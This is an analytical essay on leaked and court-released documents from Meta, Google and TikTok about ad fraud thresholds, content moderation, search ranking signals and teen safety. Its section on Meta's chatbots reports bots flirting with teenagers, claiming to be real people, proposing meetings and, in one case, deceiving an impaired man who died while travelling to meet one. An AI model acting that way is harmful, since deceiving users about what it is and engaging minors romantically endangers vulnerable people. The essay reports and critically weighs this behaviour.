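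Meta agreed only in part to separate accounts listed for commercial reasons from those listed for human rights reasons, arguing that the two often overlap. It refused to label protected accounts publicly because labels might attract hackers and people trying to exploit the system. It also refused to publish how many views rule-breaking posts get during review, so outsiders still have no regular measure of the harm that the Neymar case exposed.

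According to the Oversight Board's *Q2 2023 Transparency Report*, Meta cut the list of exemptions by 55% and cleared the backlog for listed accounts. For 90% of the jobs created in the first half of 2023, resolution time fell by 96% compared with the previous six months. These are Meta's own figures, and the 96% figure leaves out a tenth of the jobs, which could include those with the longest delays.

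Meta renamed the list-based review in April 2024. According to Meta's public description as of November 2024, the list still included "advertisers of high value" to "protect revenue". The description also still gave the count of accounts from October 2021. Users can now fill in a form asking Meta to take them off the list, but Meta won't tell them whether they were ever on it.

According to *H1 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* (Turner, 2025), the cross-check teams asked the Board in March 2025 how to extend protection to more users. This led Meta to invest more in a separate system that sends a post to several reviewers and follows the majority, so one lenient reviewer cannot decide the outcome. Cross-check appears to be still running in 2026, but *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* (Turner, 2026), Meta's March summary of its work with the Board, does not mention it.

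The Board remains an adviser. MediaPost's *Meta To Continue Funding Oversight Board Through 2028* reports that Meta implemented about 75% of the more than 300 recommendations it received between 2020 and 2025. But Meta can make major changes that the Board criticises only afterwards. Dawn's *Facebook board admits frustrations in oversight work* (2025) reports that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, ended the US fact-checking programme in January 2025. Three months later the Board said Meta had made the decision "hastily".

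### Would the Board have found out anyway?

The Board knew about cross-check four months before the Journal's report. It had already asked good questions about the programme and would probably have kept asking, but Facebook had declined to provide error rates and had not explained how it chose accounts, and the Board could not force it to do either. Facebook briefed the Board on the programme, shared the internal documents and requested a full review only after the leak.

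The leak made the Oversight Board's questions more precise. When the Board asked whether famous users received lighter penalties, Meta replied that it had no statistically significant data and knew of no research on the subject. But Meta gave a specific answer about Neymar, whose case the Board knew from the leak. The Board attributed its inquiry to Meta's failure to disclose key information during the Trump case, and without Haugen's documents it would have had trouble knowing how much was missing. Leaks, rather than the Board, also revealed Meta's later internal rules for scam advertisers and chatbots.

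## Meta's internal rules for scam advertisers and chatbots

In 2025 Reuters reported on two sets of internal Meta documents. Staff in departments from finance to lobbying wrote the first, on fraudulent advertising, over about four years. The second is a rulebook on what the company's chatbots may say. The stories won a Pulitzer Prize in 2026, and The Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters* reprints them. Reuters also placed a fake advert and chatted with the bots, so readers can compare the documents with what an outsider could observe.

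### From suspicion to a higher price

To advertise on Facebook or Instagram, a business usually needs only a user account, which requires a name, a birthdate and an email address or phone number. Before an advertiser competes with others in an automated auction, Meta's software estimates how likely that advertiser is to be committing fraud.

According to the documents, Meta banned an advertiser only if its systems calculated at least a 95% chance of fraud. Likely scammers below this threshold could keep advertising but had to pay more to win ad auctions. Meta introduced these surcharges, which it called "penalty bids", in 2024 to reduce scammers' profits and the number of people who saw their adverts. Meta would sell fewer scam adverts, but the higher prices would make up for some of the lost revenue.

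Meta spokesman Andy Stone said that in tests over the following months, scam reports declined and advertising revenue fell slightly. If he is right, the penalty did some good and did not make Meta money overall. Reuters gives no figure for either decline.

Meta also counted strikes against advertisers. According to a 2024 document, Meta would block a small advertiser only after flagging it for financial fraud at least eight times. Some big spenders, known as "High Value Accounts", could collect more than 500 strikes and stay active. Reuters does not explain how the strikes related to the fraud score.

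Meta applied the penalty to Beijing Tengze Technology, a Chinese company that was one of its 200 largest advertisers. In 2024 Meta found that more than half of the company's adverts broke the rules on deceptive practices. It kept the company as a customer and charged it more, so the surcharge applied to an advertiser Meta had already found breaking its rules, rather than one it only suspected. Meta says it later cut ties with the company but does not say when.

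### A thousand advertisers scored at 90%

Suppose the software gives 1,000 advertisers a score of exactly 90%. If the score is accurate, nine in ten of them are frauds:

1,000 × 0.90 = 900 frauds
1,000 × 0.10 = 100 honest businesses

All 1,000 advertisers score below 95%, so Meta bans none of them on the basis of the score. The 900 frauds keep advertising at a higher price, and the 100 honest businesses pay a surcharge for fraud they haven't committed. With a 90% threshold, Meta would have banned all 900 frauds, but also the 100 honest businesses.

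Choosing a threshold involves weighing one kind of mistake against the other. Among advertisers who score exactly 95%, there are 19 frauds for every honest business. A company that starts banning at that score treats wrongly banning one honest advertiser as about as bad as letting 19 frauds continue. The penalty narrows this imbalance slightly, since the frauds should reach fewer people.

Reuters does not report the size of the surcharge, so the effect on revenue needs invented numbers. Say the 1,000 advertisers would normally spend $1 million a month between them, and the penalty raises their prices by 25% and leads them to buy 30% fewer adverts. Meta's income from them becomes:

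$1,000,000 × 0.70 × 1.25 = $875,000

Users see 30% fewer of these adverts, but Meta loses only 12.5% of the money.

A ban can ruin a small business that depends on Facebook for customers, so there are good reasons to be careful. Whether the 95% threshold was too cautious depends partly on the accuracy of the score, which the reported documents do not establish. Meta's caution would look sensible if only 600 of 1,000 advertisers scored at 90% were frauds, but if 990 were, nearly all the advertisers protected by the threshold would be scammers.

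### How much revenue enforcement could cost

Under a February 2025 document, the team that vetted suspicious advertisers could not take actions in the first half of that year that would cost Meta more than 0.15% of its total revenue, or about $135 million out of $90 billion. The manager in charge wrote that the limit covered honest adverts blocked by mistake as well as scams, and added, "We have specific revenue guardrails."

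Meta had estimated that 10.1% of its 2024 revenue, about $16 billion, would come from adverts for scams and banned goods, a share 67 times the limit. Stone said that the 0.15% came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit. Other documents partly support this. Executives planned to cut the 10.1% to 7.3% by the end of 2025, which would hardly have been possible if every team had to stay within 0.15%. But the manager's message shows that at least one team treated the 0.15% as a constraint.

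Staff also weighed revenue in particular cases. In May 2025 they found that 800 accounts selling adverts from China had brought in $28 million in a month from adverts that broke the rules. Big Chinese advertising agencies with special protection from Meta controlled most of this spending. When one employee asked whether Meta would punish the agencies, another said no, because "the revenue impact is too high". The team proposed closing accounts worth $2.8 million a month, a tenth of the total, but first wanted to check that colleagues responsible for growth did not object. Stone said the figures were not final and that Meta had removed many dozens of accounts.

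In the second half of 2024, a special team at Meta cut the share of Chinese advertising revenue that came from banned adverts from 19% to 9%. Meta then disbanded the team, and by mid-2025 the share was back to about 16%. One document links the decision to disband it to "follow-up from Zuck" (Mark Zuckerberg). Stone said that the team was always temporary and that Zuckerberg had told staff to redouble their efforts everywhere, including in China.

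Meta replied that the documents "present a selective view that distorts Meta's approach to fraud and scams". Stone called the 10.1% estimate "rough and overly-inclusive" because it counted many legitimate adverts, and said Meta had made it to validate its planned spending on fighting fraud. Meta later arrived at a lower number, which Stone declined to give. Stone also said that user reports of scam adverts had fallen by 58% in 18 months and that Meta had removed more than 134 million pieces of scam advertising so far in 2025.

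The objection to the 10.1% estimate has some merit, because the estimate includes illegal gambling and other banned products as well as fraud. The documents also give a narrower figure of $7 billion a year, about 4% of Meta's 2024 revenue, from "higher risk" scam adverts, which showed clear signs of fraud. But executives trusted the 10.1% enough to base three years of targets on it, and Meta could settle the matter by publishing the better number.

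The fall in user reports is harder to interpret, because people who get no response may stop reporting even if they see as many scams as before. In 2023, according to another document, users filed about 100,000 valid reports a week about fraudsters who messaged them, and Meta ignored or wrongly rejected 96% of these reports.

### What a fake advert could reveal

In November 2025 the Reuters reporter Jeff Horwitz ran adverts asking people whether they wanted to earn 10% a week, which compounds to more than 14,000% a year. He told three advertising agencies in advance that the adverts would break Meta's rules, but each still set up an account for $30 or less. The adverts reached more than 20,000 people in the United States, Europe, India and Brazil and brought more than three dozen inquiries. Horwitz told those who inquired that the offer was a journalist's test. Meta's software also offered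 AI-written versions of the adverts, one of which promised "a steady weekly income with our proven system".

In an early test without such an agency, Meta's systems shut down flagged adverts immediately. The leaked documents suggest the results differed because Meta kept adverts from its main Chinese agencies online while they waited for a person to check them. Meta called this system, which closely resembles cross-check, "mistake prevention" or "whitelisting". Staff wrote that the delay was long enough for scammers to get what they wanted. Horwitz had rented accounts linked to two of those agencies, though Meta said a third account's owner was not an official partner.

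The test was good evidence that a scam advert could get through, but repeating it would not have revealed the 95% threshold, because a tester sees only whether an advert runs, not the fraud score. An advertiser who stays active might have scored 20% or 94%, or might have had a protected account. A company with poor fraud detection and a strict threshold could let through the same adverts as one with excellent detection and a lax threshold. A tester also cannot tell whether the company missed a fraud or noticed it and charged the advertiser extra.

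Penalty bids are almost as well hidden, because auction prices also change with the competition. The revenue limit was an instruction to staff, so no single advert could reveal it. Outsiders have detected skewed delivery of job and housing adverts, but only because advertisers can see who received them. Official figures had the same limitation as Horwitz's test. A British regulator found that Meta's products were involved in 54% of payment scam losses in 2023, which is strong evidence of harm but gives no information about the threshold.

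Meta also interfered with its public Ad Library, which lets anyone search for adverts by keyword and is one of the main tools for outside checks. In 2024 Japanese regulators were using the library to judge how well Meta tackled scams. Staff identified the words and celebrity names that people in Japan searched for, ran the same searches repeatedly and deleted the fraudulent adverts they found. They wrote that they aimed to make such material "not findable" for "regulators, investigators and journalists". After a few months, staff found no scam adverts in their searches for four days in a row, and Meta then used the method in other countries.

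Stone said it was disingenuous to call this misleading, because Meta removed the adverts from its platforms as well as from the library. Each deleted advert was removed from both, but if 1,000 scam adverts are running and regulators' usual searches find 100 of them, deleting those 100 clears the search results and leaves the other 900 running.

### The chatbot rulebook

The second leak was a document of more than 200 pages called "GenAI: Content Risk Standards". Meta's staff and contractors used it to decide which answers to accept when building and training chatbots for Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, which anyone aged 13 or over could use. According to the document, the company's chief ethicist and its legal, policy and engineering staff had approved it.

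Meta's internal rules permitted chatbots to engage a child in "romantic or sensual" conversation and gave sample dialogue. They also barred chatbots from describing children under 13 as sexually desirable, and *Meta, OpenAI Reinforce Guardrails* quotes a rule against describing sexual actions to a child during role play.

The document also allowed a chatbot to tell someone that doctors usually treat advanced colon cancer with healing crystals, because "there is no policy requirement for information to be accurate". A chatbot could write a paragraph arguing that Black people are less intelligent than white people. The document did not restrict chatbots from claiming to be real people or proposing to meet in person.

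The rulebook defines which chatbot replies are acceptable, though according to its introduction these are not necessarily "ideal or even preferable". Under its rules, a contractor reviewing sample chats had no reason to reject a romantic reply to a 14-year-old, so training would not steer the model away from such replies. The rulebook does not show how often the model produced them.

### Tests of the chatbots

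Outsiders had raised concerns about the chatbots before the leak. Senator Edward Markey sent Zuckerberg a letter about them in September 2023, according to Markey's office. The advocacy group ParentsTogether Action warned parents about them four months before Reuters published the rules, according to Common Dreams. The Wall Street Journal had reported that the bots flirted and engaged in sexual role play with teenagers, and Fast Company had reported that some sexually suggestive bots resembled children.

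In the Reuters test, conducted in the summer of 2025, a reporter started ordinary chats with several of Meta's characters, beginning with small talk. The bots then asked about the reporter's love life and routinely offered themselves as partners unless firmly turned down. They often suggested meeting, without any prompting, and insisted that they were real. One, "Big sis Billie", proposed a date at an actual rooftop bar in Manhattan. Reuters does not report the number of chats or describe the reporter as posing as a child, so the test cannot show how often the bots did this or how they treated minors.

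The same character had already misled a real user. In March 2025 Thongbue Wongbandue, a 76-year-old man from New Jersey with cognitive problems after a stroke, exchanged messages with it on Facebook Messenger. When he asked whether it was real, it said yes and gave him an address in New York. He fell while hurrying to catch a train to the city and died three days later. His family gave Reuters the transcript, about a thousand words long. Meta declined to comment on his death.

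The only published failure rate for Meta's chatbots comes from the company's own tests, which became evidence in a lawsuit by New Mexico's attorney general. *Meta Largely Fails to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots*, a note from NYU Tandon, reports that the chatbots broke Meta's content policies up to 67% of the time. Tandon is the engineering school of Damon McCoy, a New York University professor who was an expert witness for the case. The 67% figure is the worst result, and the rate in everyday conversations would be lower if the testers were trying to provoke bad answers, as testers usually do.

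### Permission and behaviour

The evidence on what Meta allowed and the evidence on what its chatbots did match in some places and not in others.

| Behaviour | Meta's rules | Evidence that chatbots did it |
|---|---|---|
| Romantic talk with minors | Permitted until August 2025 | Earlier reporting by the Wall Street Journal |
| Claiming to be human, proposing to meet | Not restricted | Wongbandue's transcript and Reuters' chats |
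| Recommending crystals for cancer | Permitted | None in Reuters' stories |
| Breaking Meta's content policies | Forbidden | Up to 67% of the time in Meta's tests |

A permission therefore does not prove that anything happened, and the passage about crystals might describe an answer that no user ever received. A ban also does not prove that the model followed it, since a machine-learning model does not look up a rule before answering. In a blog post about the leak, the software developer Simon Willison called such documents some of the best documentation of how these systems "can be expected to behave" and said he would like AI companies to publish more of them (Willison, 2025). They are the best evidence of what a company will tolerate, but the test results are better evidence of how its models behave.

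The leaked rulebook showed that staff had considered conversations in which a chatbot flirts with a teenager and had marked them acceptable. No test could have shown this, because someone who saw such a conversation could reasonably have assumed that the model was malfunctioning.

### Were the passages mistakes?

Meta confirmed that the document was genuine. It said that after Reuters sent questions in August 2025, it removed the parts that allowed chatbots to flirt or engage in romantic role play with children. Stone called the passages "erroneous and inconsistent with our policies". He said those policies prohibit content that sexualises children and sexualised role play between adults and minors. He also said that the conversations should never have been allowed and that enforcement had been inconsistent.

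Meta had not revised other passages that Reuters asked about, including those allowing false information and romantic role play with adults. It did not comment on the passage about race and declined to provide the new version of the rules. *Meta, OpenAI Reinforce Guardrails* reports that Meta later added rules for teenagers' use of chatbots.

The permission looks more like a decision than a slip, even though senior staff could easily miss a bad example when approving a document of over 200 pages. The permission appeared as a general rule as well as in examples, and the writers had worked out where romantic talk became unacceptable.

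Records from New Mexico's lawsuit against Meta support the same conclusion. The state sued in 2023 over Meta's feeds and its failure to protect children from predators, and later also asked for records about chatbots. Meta objected that producing them with two months left to gather evidence was "entirely infeasible", but the state won the argument at a hearing in November 2025, according to Axios' *AI chatbots loom over tech and social media lawsuits* (2025).

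Internal messages became public the following January. Reuters' *Meta CEO Zuckerberg blocked curbs on sex-talking chatbots for minors* (2026) describes documents in which Zuckerberg approved minors' access to chatbot companions after safety staff had warned that the bots were capable of sexual interactions. According to Engadget's *Mark Zuckerberg was initially opposed to parental controls for AI chatbots*, he did not want the bots to have "explicit" conversations with minors but rejected parental controls. The rulebook drew roughly the same line, forbidding explicit talk but allowing milder romance. The state chose these messages to support its case. They make it difficult to argue that nobody senior had thought about the subject, but they do not prove that Zuckerberg knew what the rulebook contained.

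### Trials, settlements and new lawsuits

The New Mexico case went to trial in early 2026. Jurors examined internal correspondence and reports on child safety and heard from executives, engineers and former employees (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). The state then asked the court to appoint a monitor for at least five years, with the power to investigate Meta's internal systems, take confidential reports from employees and publish findings. Meta replied that the state's focus on one company was a "misguided strategy" and that its demands infringed parental rights and free expression (Fortune, 2026). In August a court ordered Meta to pay $567 million into a fund for teenagers' mental health, according to *AI Agents Child Safety Sparks Laws and Lawsuits* (Mills, 2026). The case covered far more than chatbots, so the sum is not a judgment on Meta's chatbot rules.

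Most other states settled the same month. Meta agreed to pay up to $17.1 billion to end claims that it had designed Instagram to be addictive and misled the public about its safety. The Rhode Island Attorney General's Office lists the terms in *Attorney General Neronha, coalition announce largest Big Tech settlement in history* (2026). They include daily time limits for children and regular checks by an independent auditor, but none mentions chatbots. The deal ended a federal trial in its second week, before Zuckerberg could testify (Ortutay and Chan, *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*, 2026). Settlements like this bring money and new rules sooner, but they stop evidence from coming out in court.

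The leak about scam adverts has led to several lawsuits but so far little new evidence. The US Virgin Islands sued Meta in December 2025 in a complaint that repeatedly cites the Reuters investigation (Reuters, *Meta is sued by US Virgin Islands over ads for scams*, 2025). Meta said it strongly disagreed with the allegations (Horwitz, 2025). Santa Clara County in California sued in May 2026, also citing the leaked documents (Insurance Journal, *California County Suing Meta Over Scam Ads*, 2026). The county also alleges that competition from scammers drives up prices for honest advertisers (complaint published by BLB&G, 2026), which Meta's auction records could confirm or refute.

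In October 2026, Rhode Island became the first state to sue Meta over scam adverts. The state Attorney General's Office announced the suit in *Attorney General Neronha sues Meta for fraudulent advertisements*, which says Reuters reported that about 10% of Meta's annual advertising revenue comes from scams and restricted goods. The figure Reuters reported was an internal projection for a single year, and Meta disputes it. *Rhode Island Sues Meta Over Alleged Tolerance for Scam Advertising* (Horwitz and Paul, 2026) reports that Meta called the suit "unfounded" and said it had removed more than 159 million scam adverts in the past year. All three complaints draw on the same leak, so they do not corroborate one another.

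The documents mention a US Securities and Exchange Commission investigation into adverts for financial scams. The European Commission also sent Meta a formal request for information, saying there were "doubts about compliance".

The best confirmation of the advertising documents has come from Meta. Stone explained the purpose of penalty bids and the origin of the 0.15% and 10.1% figures, implicitly accepting that all three existed. In the replies that Reuters published, he did not dispute the 95% threshold. Checking how Meta applied it would require the fraud scores and a record of what happened to each advertiser. A lawsuit by the Australian mining magnate Andrew Forrest, whose likeness scammers used in cryptocurrency adverts, might produce these records. Meta argued that the claim was barred by Section 230, the US law that protects platforms from liability for what others post. A federal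 judge refused to dismiss the claim in 2024 because Meta's part in generating and optimising the adverts raised questions of fact. According to American Banker, the case is now in discovery, when each side can demand the other's records.

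## Google Search and TikTok: leaked files and records from lawsuits

Lawsuits have forced Google and TikTok to hand over internal records about how they rank web pages and videos. In 2024, confidential material from both companies also became public by accident, when Google published some of its engineering documentation and Kentucky's attorney general filed a complaint against TikTok with blacked-out passages that were still readable. Outsiders can check some of the leaked Google details against court records in which its engineers explain parts of the system. The TikTok material is harder to check because secrecy orders still cover many of the records behind the complaint.

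### Google's 14,014 attributes

On 27 March 2024 Google uploaded code to a public repository along with internal documentation for its Content Warehouse, which stores data about web pages and other content. Google removed the documentation on 7 May, but an automated service had already copied it. King (2024), a search-marketing specialist, analysed the copy in *Secrets from the Algorithm* and counted 2,596 modules, which describe types of record, and 14,014 attributes, which are the individual pieces of information in those records.

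King thought that many, perhaps most, of the attributes affected rankings but many others did not. Some modules cover YouTube, Google Books and an internal calendar, and Google had stopped using some attributes. The files contain no weights or scoring formulas, so an attribute's presence doesn't prove that it affects where a page ranks. Utsav Gandhi, writing for the University of Chicago site ProMarket, compared the files to a list of ingredients without the recipe.

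A later court exhibit helps to show why the missing weights matter. The US Department of Justice published *January 31, 2025 Call with Google Engineer Pandu Nayak* (2025), notes of a call with lawyers and an expert in its antitrust case against Google. According to the notes, Google has more than 100 raw signals and builds larger signals by adding up weighted logarithms of the raw ones. With just two raw signals, the formula might be:

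signal = a × log(good clicks) + b × log(links)

Suppose one page has 1,000 good clicks and 10 links, and another has 100 good clicks and 1,000 links. In base 10, the logarithms are 3 and 1 for the first page, and 2 and 3 for the second. The weights determine which page scores higher:

| Weights | First page | Second page |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks count three times as much as links | (3 × 3) + 1 = 10 | (3 × 2) + 3 = 9 |
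| Clicks and links count equally | 3 + 1 = 4 | 2 + 3 = 5 |

These numbers are invented, but anyone who has only the names of Google's attributes faces the same problem.

Google told the trade news site Search Engine Roundtable that the files were genuine. It cautioned against assumptions based on "out-of-context, outdated, or incomplete information" but did not identify any attribute as outdated. The U.S. Department of Justice's *February 18, 2025 Call with Google Engineer HJ Kim* (2025) records Hyung-Jin Kim saying that the leak named components of the ranking system but did not give the "curves and thresholds", meaning how Google converts a raw measurement into a score. Google was then resisting demands to share its data with rivals, which gave it a reason to stress how much that data would reveal, but no obvious reason to confirm that the leaked names were real.

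### Clicks and NavBoost

Gary Illyes, an analyst on Google's search team who advises website owners, once told an interviewer that "using clicks directly in ranking would be a mistake". He said Google used clicks mainly for evaluation and experiments. In a later online discussion, he dismissed theories about how often people click on a result and how long they stay on the page as "generally made up crap".

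Nayak's testimony at the antitrust trial contradicted the impression these remarks gave. *How Google Search and ranking works, according to Google's Pandu Nayak*, a summary of the testimony, dates it to October 2023, about seven months before King's analysis of the leak. According to King, Nayak described NavBoost, a system dating from about 2005 that uses clicks to move results up or down. It once used the previous 18 months of clicks and now uses 13 months.

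Eric Lehman, a former Google engineer quoted in Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Navboost Is Not A Machine Learning System & More DOJ Leaks*, called NavBoost "just a big table". For each search query, the table records how many clicks each page received. According to the notes of Nayak's call, Google can also break the counts down by location and device type.

The leaked files mention NavBoost 84 times and distinguish between "good", "bad" and "last longest" clicks. King interprets "last longest" as marking the result on which a searcher spent the most time. In September 2025, Judge Amit Mehta wrote that Google trains NavBoost on 13 months of user data, and that Microsoft's Bing would need more than 17 years to receive that much (quoted in Search Engine Roundtable's *New Court Docs*, 2025).

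Sworn testimony therefore settled that clicks affect rankings, and the leak added detail about the kinds of clicks Google records. Kim's notes also undermine the "made up crap" remark, because they list clicks as one of three fundamental signals and define them, historically, as how long a user stayed on a page before returning to the results.

Illyes's earlier remark is easier to defend because of the word "directly". Google combines clicks with other signals and, according to Nayak's notes, avoids simply predicting clicks because people can easily manipulate them. But a website owner who relied on Illyes's remarks would have wrongly concluded that searchers' clicks did not affect a page's rank.

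### Site-wide authority and Chrome data

Illyes wrote in 2016 that Google didn't really have "overall domain authority". John Mueller, another Google search representative, said in a video that Google had no website authority score. King accepts that some denials may have been narrowly true, since "Domain Authority" is also the name of a metric from the company Moz, but Mueller's wording is harder to excuse that way.

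The files list an attribute called "siteAuthority", which, according to the files, Google applies in Q*, its measure of page quality. This settled that Google had a site-wide measure in 2024, but not whether it mattered much. Kim's notes are better evidence on that point. They describe Q* as "incredibly important" and largely dependent on the site rather than the query. Kim had started the page-quality team about 17 years earlier, so Google probably had some measure of quality when Illyes wrote in 2016, though the notes do not date the site-wide score. Neither the files nor the notes are sworn, but they support each other.

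The evidence on Chrome, Google's web browser, is less complete. Matt Cutts, a former Google engineer, said that Google did not use Chrome data in its unpaid search results, and Mueller later said much the same. The leaked files include an attribute for "Site-level Chrome views" in a module on page quality. Kim's notes mention a popularity signal that "uses Chrome data", which contradicts the denials more directly than an attribute's name does.

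Two exhibits suggested that Google measured popularity partly by visits recorded in Chrome, but the government had offered no testimony about this. Judge Mehta wrote that the court "can say no more" and would not order Google to share the data on "an uncertain record". It seems very likely that Google has used Chrome data in ranking, but no sworn source in the published material confirms it or shows how much the data affects rankings.

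### The supposed sandbox

Website owners have long suspected that Google keeps new sites in a "sandbox", a waiting period before they can rank well. When someone asked Mueller in 2019 how long it usually took a new site to get out, he replied, "There is no sandbox."

The leaked files describe an attribute, "hostAge", which Google uses "to sandbox fresh spam in serving time". King concluded that there was a sandbox after all. Gandhi also took the attribute as evidence against Google's claim that new sites don't have to wait, and asked why Google would collect a site's age without using it.

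According to the description, Google uses the age to deal with new spam, which answers Gandhi's question but does not show that Google holds back legitimate new sites. Both the description and Mueller's answer could be accurate if Google restricts only new sites that look like spam. The documentation alone does not establish whether age causes any difference in rank. Researchers could investigate by tracking legitimate new sites and comparing them with older ones that have similar content and links.

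### What Google must share with rivals

In 2024 Judge Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained monopolies in search and search advertising. He set out remedies in September 2025 and finalised them in December, in an opinion that runs to 95 pages according to Courthouse News' *Federal judge largely sides with DOJ in finalizing remedy for Google search* (2025). Google must give qualified competitors a spam score for each page in its web index, along with data on searches and clicks.

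This data could reveal far more than the leak did. Kim's notes repeatedly say that competitors could use such data to work out Google's signals, including the curves and thresholds missing from the leaked files. But the order gives the data to competitors, not to the public.

Google had appealed by January 2026. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Search Monopoly Appeal Legal Docs Mention Search Signals* (2026) quotes an affidavit from Elizabeth Reid, the head of Google Search. She swore that sharing the data would cause immediate and irreparable harm, and that a leak of spam scores would help spammers choose which websites to buy or hack.

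Reid's argument is a good reason not to publish the scores, but it does not excuse misleading denials. Google's representatives could have refused to discuss clicks, as King suggested they do in future.

### Kentucky's faulty redactions

Fourteen state attorneys general investigated TikTok for more than two years and obtained internal documents, messages and data. Allyn, Goodman and Kerr (2024) reported in *States probed TikTok for years*, for the American broadcaster NPR, that the attorneys general had signed confidentiality agreements with the company. The states therefore blacked out the confidential passages in their complaints when they sued TikTok on 8 October 2024.

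Kentucky's complaint against TikTok had black boxes over the redacted text, but the text was still in the file. Sylvia Goodman of Kentucky Public Radio copied it into a new document, which revealed about 30 pages of secret material. Goodman said this was the first method she tried, in Louisville Public Media's *Kentucky's TikTok lawsuit revealed executives knew about app's effect on teens*.

The next day, at the attorney general's request, a judge sealed the entire complaint, including the parts that had never been secret. Copies already in circulation remained available, and MediaPost found one on a local news site the following Monday (*Kentucky AG Leaks TikTok Data About Metrics, Teen Addiction*).

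The leaked material came from records that TikTok was legally compelled to produce. It consisted mostly of the state's summaries of those records, with short quotations, rather than the documents themselves. The difference between the company's words and the state's reading of them is considerable. The Kentucky Attorney General's *Complaint* (2024) gives a reference number for each document, which helps the court and TikTok check the quotations but doesn't help readers who lack access to the documents.

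| Subject | Words attributed to TikTok's documents or staff | Kentucky's reading |
|---|---|---|
| People's looks | "A high volume of … not attractive subjects" in the main feed | TikTok changed the algorithm to show fewer of them, promoting "a narrow beauty norm" |
| 260 videos | "Habit moment" | An average user is "likely to become addicted" in under 35 minutes |
| Screen-time tool | "Improving public trust in the TikTok platform via media coverage" | TikTok intended the tool mainly as public relations |

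### Fewer "not attractive" people

TikTok's "For You" feed recommends videos based largely on what a user has watched, liked or searched for. Kentucky says TikTok changed the algorithm to make unattractive people less visible after an internal report criticized their presence in the feed. Allyn, Goodman and Kerr (2024) describe the change similarly in *Shocking revelations about teens in redacted TikTok documents*.

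The quotation shows that someone at TikTok treated people's looks as a problem with the feed. The published account of the change is in the state's words and does not explain how TikTok judged attractiveness, how much visibility people lost or how long the change lasted.

An outside test could not easily have proved the state's claim. Researchers might find that people rated as attractive get more views, but an algorithm that only followed viewers' preferences could produce the same pattern. The full internal report and a record of changes to the algorithm could show whether TikTok deliberately added a penalty.

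### From a habit to an addiction

The state's 35-minute figure comes from multiplying 260 videos by eight seconds, which the complaint gives as how short a TikTok video can be:

260 × 8 seconds = 2,080 seconds, or 34 minutes 40 seconds

This requires watching 260 of these very short videos in a row. At an average of 30 seconds each, that would take two hours and ten minutes. *TikTok was aware of risks kids and teens face on its platform*, an Associated Press story published by KSL, also reports that TikTok's "habit moment" was 260 videos or more during the first week of having an account, or about 37 videos a day.

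The complaint's 35-minute passage leaves out the week and replaces "habit" with "addicted". TikTok used the 260-video figure in presentations about keeping users, so it may only mark the point after which people are more likely to return. People who already like the app will watch more videos and return more often, so this pattern would not prove that watching 260 videos causes a habit, let alone an addiction.

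Other documents better support the state's broader concern. An internal report called compulsive use "rampant", and the complaint quotes a recording in which an executive says the product has compulsive use "baked into it". TikTok's research also linked compulsive use to anxiety and poorer memory, but this correlation does not establish that the app caused them.

### The screen-time tool

TikTok introduced a 60-minute daily screen-time limit for teenagers in March 2023, saying it would help them manage their time. The limit is a prompt that users can easily bypass. According to the complaint, TikTok had three measures of success for the tool, the first of which was public trust, and none of them was reducing teenagers' screen time.

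In a TikTok experiment, prompts from a tool with a nominal 60-minute daily limit cut teenagers' average use from 108.5 minutes a day to 107, or about 1.4%. A project manager wrote, "Our goal is not to reduce the time spent." Kentucky also says TikTok planned to "revisit the design" if use fell by more than 10%, which would have meant a drop to below about 98 minutes a day.

The state's reading is better supported here than in the other two examples, because the project manager's words contradict the impression that a screen-time limit gives. The result shows that TikTok knew, before promoting the tool, that it reduced average use only slightly. This doesn't prove the tool was useless to everyone, since it could still have helped people notice how long they had spent on the app.

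### Moderation thresholds

The exposed pages also describe rules that users could not easily discover. Software screened videos first, and human moderators reviewed a video only after it reached a certain number of views. Allyn and colleagues report that an internal study found self-harm videos that had received more than 75,000 views before TikTok removed them. TikTok also told moderators not to act on reports that a user was under 13 unless the account itself identified the user as under 13.

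TikTok also estimated its "leakage", the share of certain rule-breaking material it failed to remove. The rates ranged from about 30% to 100% across several categories of content harmful to minors. Some of these percentages could have come from small samples, since 9 out of 23 is 39.13% and 17 out of 56 is 30.36%. The samples may have been larger, but it is unsafe to treat the rates as precise without the counts. According to the Associated Press, TikTok's own staff called some of its published moderation figures "largely misleading".

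### TikTok's reply

TikTok spokesman Alex Haurek said the complaint "cherry-picks misleading quotes and takes outdated documents out of context". He also pointed to the company's removal of suspected underage users, its default screen-time limits and its privacy settings for users under 16, and called it "highly irresponsible" to publish information that was under a court seal.

The objection about context is reasonable because the state's lawyers chose quotations that support their case, and, as with the habit figure, their interpretation can add to what the documents say. But TikTok could supply the missing context by releasing the reports with their dates and surrounding pages. Keeping them confidential protects the company from embarrassment but also prevents outsiders from checking whether the state has represented the passages fairly.

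### Oaths and secrecy orders

A lawsuit can supply the explanations that leaked files lack. Lawyers can question a witness under oath about what a term means and how staff use a system, as they did with Nayak about NavBoost and with a deportation officer about ELITE. But a lawsuit also produces unsworn material, including complaints and the notes of Nayak's and Kim's calls, that needs more caution than testimony.

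Secrecy orders can keep even sworn explanations from the public. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Sealed Transcript of Bench Trial, Day 5* (2023) covers a sealed afternoon of the Google trial, and the public version is redacted. The published notes of Kim's call are marked as subject to a protective order, and the details under their heading about ranking curves are missing.

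Judges do not always accept a company's claims of secrecy. In Utah's case about TikTok's live-streaming feature, the state largely redacted 28 of the complaint's 176 paragraphs because TikTok classed the material as confidential business records or trade secrets. TikTok fought to keep the redactions, but in December 2024 a judge left only ten paragraphs redacted, mostly because they revealed what people earned on the platform, according to Route Fifty's *New court records claim TikTok knew its LIVE feature was used to groom children* (2025).

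Disclosure in one court can also weaken the case for secrecy in another. In March 2025, a Vermont judge let TikTok hide the hours of the night when the state's teenagers had their longest average sessions. By June, filings in New Jersey and Washington, D.C., had revealed the same or nearly the same hours. The Vermont Superior Court removed the redaction in its *Opinion and Order on the State's Motion for Reconsideration* because TikTok had not explained how hiding the Vermont hours still gave it a competitive advantage. The judge refused the state's request to lift the seal more broadly.

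In January, ahead of the 2026 trials over social media addiction, the advocacy group Tech Oversight Project published *Unsealed Court Documents Show Teen Addiction Was Big Tech's "Top Priority"* (2026), a report on newly unsealed records from TikTok, Meta, Google and Snap. The group calls the records "smoking-gun evidence" that the companies deliberately addicted young people. It selected them to make that case, so they need to be checked against the full documents, as Kentucky's quotations do.

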